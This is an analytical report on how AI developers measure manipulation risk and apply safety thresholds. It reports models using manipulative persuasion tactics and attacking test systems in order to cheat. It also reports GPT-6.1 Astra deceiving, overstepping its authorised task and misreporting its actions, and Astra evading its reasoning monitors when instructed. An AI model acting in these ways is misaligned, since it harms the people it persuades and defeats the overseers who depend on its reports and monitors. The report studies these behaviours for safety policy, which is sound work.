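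People may be harder to influence on investments, in which case the cards correct for this as they should. But the cards also differed in style, with the health cards resembling reviews from a focus group and the finance cards resembling the views of analysts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the ratio would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76, and the model would have looked worse than the cards.

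Researchers have not agreed on a baseline. Google's comparison group read one-sided arguments, so its ratios measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading them. The study that compared models with champion debaters used a neutral chat on an unrelated topic as its baseline, so it measured the effect of the whole argument. A ranking against humans measures how models compare with people. A threshold could be based on any of these measures, but a number from one can't be applied to another.

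Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become much more convinced of their views but more likely to act or give up money. Whether they count as easier to manipulate depends on which outcome the developer picks.

### Gemini's results against Google's manipulation level

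Google first reported a result against its manipulation level in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). Of the 610 British participants in the test, 421 talked to a model and 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold.

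Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gave the model's highest odds ratio as 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and again placed it below the alert threshold. Neither document gives the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro's score of 4.76 in the finance part of the larger study would have set off the alert.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both when testers told it to persuade and when they only asked it to help someone decide. This had little effect on the assessment, because Google's threshold is based on what a model can achieve rather than how often it uses these tactics.

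In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) argue that the test was too small to support Google's reassuring comparison. They point out that the odds ratio for switching sides more than doubled between the two models, but the uncertainty was too large for the increase to be statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro really is more persuasive.

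Suppose that in a test of about the same size, 210 people who talk to a model start out disagreeing with it, and 103 switch sides. Of 94 similar people who read the cards, 30 switch. The odds ratio is about 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4. If a new model truly doubled that ratio and the developer repeated the test on the same number of new people, the developer would have slightly less than an even chance of finding a significant difference between the two models.

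With this design, a developer would need about 9,500 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the odds. If it instead randomly assigned people to the old model or the new one and compared those two groups directly, it would need only about 1,800 people per model. A large company could therefore easily afford to fix this weakness in Google's test.

Google isn't the only developer testing for this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

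### Models in place of people

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models on people, but for its 2026 update it used other models as the audience. The ten models tested reversed another model's attitude between 82.2% and 98.8% of the time in one experiment, and changed how a model voted between 65.3% and 94.4% of the time in the other.

The two experiments ranked the models very differently. ByteDance's Doubao came last at reversing attitudes but first at changing votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes and came seventh on votes. Every model scored above 60% in both experiments, the threshold the laboratory had set in 2025 for its yellow zone, so the threshold couldn't distinguish between the models.

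The choice of simulated audience matters just as much. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7b, to resist persuasion, and had the same eight models try to persuade it before and after the training. OpenAI's o4-mini was the weakest persuader against the original version and the third strongest against the trained one. A developer that updated its simulated audience between two releases could therefore record a change in danger caused only by the new audience.

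Simulated users also changed the propensity results in Google's study. When models rather than people played the users, the share of Gemini's replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering, probably because simulated users talk differently from real ones. Simulations are still useful for finding problems quickly, but a threshold based on them would need regular checks against results from people.

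### Whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion

Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade rather than whether it succeeds. One model is instructed to persuade, a second plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from matters of taste to conspiracy theories and extreme harm, including torture and human trafficking.

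In 2025, GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with extreme acts. When researchers asked it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. OpenAI's safeguards had covered direct requests for help much better than requests to persuade others.

The test is fairly reliable at counting attempts. The judging model agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. Using a different judge usually changed GPT-4o's attempt rate on the extreme topics by less than 10 percentage points, though one judge lowered it from 71% to 57%. But the test can't grade how strong an attempt is, because the judging model did no better than chance when scoring strength on a 100-point scale.

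Developers can act on these results. FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that harmful attempts fell sharply in newer models after it disclosed its findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the extreme topics.

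Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, made an attempt about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the high setting, its rate was only about 25%. Yet outside testers hired by Google had given a similar version of the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. Both results could be right, since the two sets of testers prompted the model differently and counted different things. But the results would lead to opposite decisions about a release, so a threshold for propensity has to specify the instructions and settings used in the test.

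Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the model behaves once someone tampers with it. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on the extreme topics fell from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%. This kind of test suits models that a company runs on its own computers but is a poor guide for models whose weights are published.

### What short experiments can't reach

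Google's participants each had one conversation, but reliance on a chatbot, or a false belief that grows with each reassuring answer, may take weeks to develop. OpenAI and MIT ran a longer study that followed 981 people for four weeks. A developer is unlikely to delay every release that long, and a four-week study would still miss harm that takes a year to develop.

A company could instead run long studies on models it has already released and check whether scores on the short test predict the results. If they do, the short test is good enough for new models. If they don't, the company at least knows that it shouldn't be reassured by a low score.

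Ethics is a harder limit, because Google's level concerns high-stakes situations and researchers can't put participants at serious risk. Participants in its study could lose a few dollars at most, and the supplements didn't exist. Somebody who gives up a $1 bonus after talking to a chatbot might be much more careful with their savings. But the study could also understate the risk, since a frightened patient or a lonely teenager may be much easier to influence than a healthy adult doing paid surveys.

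Secret experiments would be more realistic, but an undisclosed study on the ChangeMyView forum drew serious ethical objections even though it avoided the most dangerous topics. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is looking for ethical ways to test influence over deeply held personal beliefs. The company also plans to extend its testing to audio, video and models that can act independently.

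The March study measured only direct text conversations with a model. It doesn't cover campaigns that use a model to write posts, which is how most known influence operations have used AI.

### The same standard applied to biology

Biological risk is supposed to be easier to measure than manipulation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

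The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Suppose the researchers had split the novices evenly and 10% of those without a model had succeeded. The trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting the models' help only if they raised the success rate to about 27%. It would probably have missed a model that doubled the rate to 20%. Kowal and colleagues found the same weakness in Google's manipulation test.

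Results also arrive late. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from an outside laboratory trial with novices, but the trial had used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the other evidence was indirect. Google says that the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and that its estimates of how much harm an attack would do are highly uncertain.

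Anthropic had a similar experience. After more than two years with its policy, it wrote that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to convince other companies and governments to act.

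If a threshold required a test that clearly shows when a model becomes dangerous, biology would fail too.

### Harder to measure, or less studied

Measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities is arguably easier for manipulation than for biology. Google could recruit 10,101 people because a conversation takes minutes and needs no laboratory. Researchers can also observe a real change of opinion, while biologists have to use a harmless stand-in for a weapon. Samples are small, baselines inconsistent and thresholds unpublished because the field is young. Google introduced its manipulation level only in September 2025. More money and a few shared standards would solve most of these problems.

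Inferring severe harm from a measured effect is harder for manipulation than for biology, because the damage depends so much on how many people the model reaches. The same odds ratio could be harmless in a product with a thousand users and worrying in one with 800 million. More studies may not help, since no test of the model alone can measure its reach.

Anthropic's reason in 2025, "not yet understood", described the research fairly but is a weak reason for having no threshold at all. Developers act on ambiguous biology results because a mistake could kill a very large number of people. The better argument for treating manipulation differently is about severity, since a mistake would probably do less harm.

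### What a usable trigger would specify

Manipulation testing could follow the example of Google's cyber tests, in which an easier test triggered an alert and a harder one informed the decision. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 attacks that were more realistic and had to be completed from start to finish. It completed none, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

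A developer could write a similar rule for manipulation. Here is an invented one:

- Testers compare the new model with an older open-weight model, which anyone can still run years later, and with professional fundraisers who have the same task.
- In each of three countries, about 2,000 people talk to each model about voting, savings or medical treatment.
- The testers switch off the new model's refusals and publish its instructions and settings. They run it once with permission to use any tactic, and once with orders to be accurate and open about its aim.
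- They count how many people switch sides and how many give up real money.
- The alert goes off unless the results rule out, with 95% confidence, that the new model has more than twice the older model's odds of success on either count.

The last condition puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the alert required a statistically significant increase, a company could avoid it by running a small test, since small tests rarely find significant differences. Under this condition, the wide uncertainty from a small test sets off the alert, so the company has a reason to recruit more people.

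The fixed comparison model keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. The two sets of instructions help separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. If the model does nearly as well when it is honest and open, training it to avoid manipulative tactics won't reduce its influence much, and the developer has to decide whether persuasive power alone is concerning.

The "more than twice" threshold is arbitrary, and no experiment could show that it is the right one. A company might reasonably set a stricter threshold for a model it plans to offer to hundreds of millions of people. An alert would justify a longer study, limits on political campaigns' use of the model and closer monitoring after release. To withhold the model, the developer would also need a convincing account of who would use it, how many people they would reach and what damage would follow.

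## Whether thresholds hold when a model reaches them

An alert threshold for manipulation is useful only if the company acts when a model reaches it. Google placed its Gemini 3 models below its manipulation threshold, and OpenAI dropped its persuasion category before reporting any model above medium risk. The evidence on what companies do when a model reaches a threshold therefore has to come from the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

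### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model was past its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it could no longer do this for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was past the threshold. In one trial, people drawing up a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 63% with the model's help and about 25% with only the internet. Anthropic followed its policy, which required it to treat a model as past the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise.

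The safeguards included more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, making it hard to copy such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these safeguards, so the threshold did lead it to treat the two models differently.

There is no sign that the threshold delayed the release. Anthropic had prepared for the threshold, and in early 2025 had published tests of a filter that cut the success rate of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) from 86% to 4.4%. The system is meant to let a company cross a threshold without delay if its safeguards are ready.

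Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet just before it applied. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of its policy reduced the types of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the standard no longer required stopping employees with access to systems that process the weights. This change may have been realistic, since trusted insiders are very hard to defend against. But if a company can revise a requirement the week before it has to meet it, the main limit on the company is which changes it is willing to defend in public.

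### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on internal tests from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

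OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. But it had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune linked the pause to the framework's promise to stop at the Critical level. At least one measure clearly came from the threshold. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, but it required this only in training and testing for other models at least as capable as Sol.

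OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, by which time it had set higher security standards for the systems the run would use. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI designated as Critical.

The evidence was strong. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

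OpenAI needed safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. It tested the misuse safeguards with jailbreaks designed to get help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relies on filters, investigations of suspicious accounts, and stricter refusals for users it considers high-risk.

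OpenAI built a test for harmful actions by models, based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that such results don't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

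OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards could pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

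OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakened the case for release, but OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

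OpenAI had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified sufficient safeguards. It did stop a lot of work, but Astra training that met the new controls continued in August, and the largest run restarted four days before the designation.

OpenAI can reply that the duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical, and that it had the safeguards by then. This is a reasonable reading, and OpenAI deserves credit for acting more than three weeks earlier, when Critical was only a possibility. It changed what it did because of the threshold, at considerable expense.

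The standard for going ahead is the weaker part. OpenAI had no updated framework in place. It worked out what Critical safeguards should be while its plans for a valuable model depended on them, then judged that they would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it uses for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned in 2025 that a document with no stated level of assurance "isn't much of a commitment". In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have said what standard Astra would have to meet in September.

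The case also explains why OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Axios reported that most of the document dates to 2023, and its *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that many of the framework's concerns were theoretical at the time. The framework concentrates on what a model could do after release, but the trouble in 2026 occurred inside the company, during testing. OpenAI now wants rules that combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training, so that a model's behaviour can delay work even if its test scores cross no new threshold.

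### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

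No threshold OpenAI had published required this. The capability levels concern what a model can do, and nobody reported that GPT-6.1 had reached a new one. As the successor to a Critical model, it would presumably have needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI can defend such safeguards in several ways, for example by pointing to effective supervision, and its framework doesn't specify how many of these arguments must succeed or how much deception is too much. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 with heavy monitoring and claimed to be following its rules.

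After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. This promise, the closest thing to a published rule, concerns propensity (how a model tends to behave) and seems to have had more effect here than any capability threshold.

People who favour governing behaviour can therefore point to GPT-6.1 as a success. But OpenAI could give the model up fairly easily. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new. Because the bar behind the decision is unpublished, outsiders cannot predict what the company would do with a model it badly needed.

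OpenAI has since made its judgement somewhat easier to check. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, will work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Anthropic also went beyond its published rules that autumn. In August it argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios. But in November, nine months after deleting its promise to pause, it paused general releases of new advanced models. Companies evidently hold models back even when no threshold requires it, but it is much less clear that they would if a competitor were about to overtake them.

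### When a competitor goes first

Each of the three developers has left itself a way to accept more risk if its competitors are less careful.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Fortune reported in 2025 that this could extend to releasing a critical-risk model. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and may then adjust its safeguards only if:

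- it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards could do less to reduce the danger if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model.

On its own, the last condition sets a very low minimum. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition should prevent such a drop, since a second badly protected model would give attackers another chance and perhaps a better tool, but OpenAI decides whether the increase in risk is meaningful.

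Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions because it gives governments and customers a warning and makes the clause embarrassing to use. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its public account of Astra. However, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework requires no special announcement when they do.

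Google DeepMind has no separate clause of this kind, but before a release it considers, among other factors, what other public models can already do. The reasoning is much the same, that withholding an ability anyone can download disadvantages users and protects few people.

This fits poorly with the fixed baseline in Google's definition of its thresholds, because the release decision compares risk against a baseline that moves. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk by 10%. Each can say that its own contribution is small, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Critics of marginal-risk arguments therefore want companies to report the total risk as well as their own addition to it, which Anthropic now has to do in its Risk Reports.

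### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic has broadened the exceptions in its policy. In 2023 it foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By late 2024 the policy had a footnote, similar to OpenAI's later clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

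In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the promise to stop with the current mix of plans for Anthropic itself and recommendations for the industry. It also added a roadmap of publicly stated safety goals, and Anthropic would grade its own progress toward them.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguity of its thresholds. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to write similar rules, but they had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

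The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

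Critics answer that competition was the reason for making a promise in the first place. A company hardly needs one when being careful has no downside. Each developer can also make the same argument about the others, and then nobody stops. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* he worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold is supposed to provide such a moment.

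If a company would break a promise under pressure, an honest statement of what it will do is better, because other people may rely on the promise. Anthropic's new policy comes closer to such a statement, but it also makes the company's behaviour harder to predict, because its leaders now weigh risks against benefits afresh in each report.

Competitor clauses would matter less if a law required the same of every developer. OpenAI has called for this too in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which asks governments to harmonise their rules on transparency and accountability, strengthen public bodies that test models before release, and require developers to secure their systems.

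### What California and New York make binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both apply most of their duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

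| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

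Neither law sets a capability threshold or requires a company to withhold a model at a particular level of risk. Each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds, and the law requires the company to follow it. In California, a company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally raise a threshold that was about to stop a release. But the state can penalise it for misleading statements about whether it is following its framework.

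A dispute in February 2026 showed that whether safeguards apply can depend on a framework's wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattack. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking SB 53 by not applying the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework seemed to require for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

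In May 2026, OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework for California. The Frontier Governance Framework's top cyber tier copies the wording of the earlier Critical threshold but omits the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards. It requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. If OpenAI had ignored the instruction to halt in Astra's case, California would therefore have had a weak basis for enforcing it.

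### Whether the laws reach manipulation

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm and by how it happens. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
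- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

New York's amended law follows the same definition, which doesn't cover political manipulation. If a campaign used a model to swing an election, the harm would not be of a kind the definition includes, and people would be directing the model. If a chatbot persuaded 2 million older people not to get a vaccine, thousands might die, but not through any of the three routes. A chatbot that reinforced users' delusions would also fall outside the definition unless its conduct amounted to one of the listed crimes.

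Fraud is a partial exception, because California's definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. A scam that a model ran without meaningful human supervision could qualify if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, 250 times the losses in the hypothetical $4 million scam. A scam run by a gang that used the model to write its messages would not qualify.

The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This requirement protects developers' oversight of their models, but not the public from attempts to manipulate its opinions.

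A company could still put a manipulation threshold in the framework it publishes under these laws. It is uncertain whether a state could enforce that threshold, because the laws require frameworks for catastrophic risk as they define it. The state would have a better case if the company falsely claimed to have tested a model for manipulation. Of these sets of rules, only the EU's Code of Practice names manipulation and requires companies to set tiers for it.

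### What a manipulation threshold would have changed

If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a Tracked Category in 2025, with High and Critical levels like those for its other risks, it would have had to test Astra for persuasion before release and publish the result. By then, other researchers had found that models such as GPT-5.4 could out-persuade champion debaters in text conversations. OpenAI probably could not have ruled out that Astra had reached the High level, and under the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4, it would then have had to treat Astra as having reached it.

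That would have obliged OpenAI to write down how somebody could use the model to cause severe harm through persuasion, which safeguards would prevent it, and how well they worked. The safeguards might have included identity checks for customers sending political messages in bulk and tests of how quickly OpenAI detects a covert campaign. OpenAI already bans and investigates such campaigns, but a launch would have depended on showing that those measures were good enough.

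A threshold for persuasion probably wouldn't have kept Astra off the market for long. Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it activated the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's solution for Astra would also have been hard to apply to persuasion. OpenAI could limit the advanced cyber functions to a few testers and still give most other users a useful product, but it couldn't have restricted persuasive skill in the same way without making the model worse at ordinary writing and explaining.

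The competitor clauses would have weakened a manipulation threshold more than a cybersecurity one. Astra could do things in cybersecurity that OpenAI's earlier models could not. In persuasion, a small open model with extra training had already matched a version of GPT-4o, and anyone can download such a model. A company releasing a persuasive model could plausibly argue that it was adding little to what the public already had. The threshold would have constrained a company most if its model was well ahead of the public ones or its product reached far more people.

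A manipulation threshold also would not have given California or New York a clear power to stop a release. If OpenAI had decided in September 2026 that Astra's persuasion safeguards were sufficient, its board could have reversed the decision, but neither state could have under these laws.
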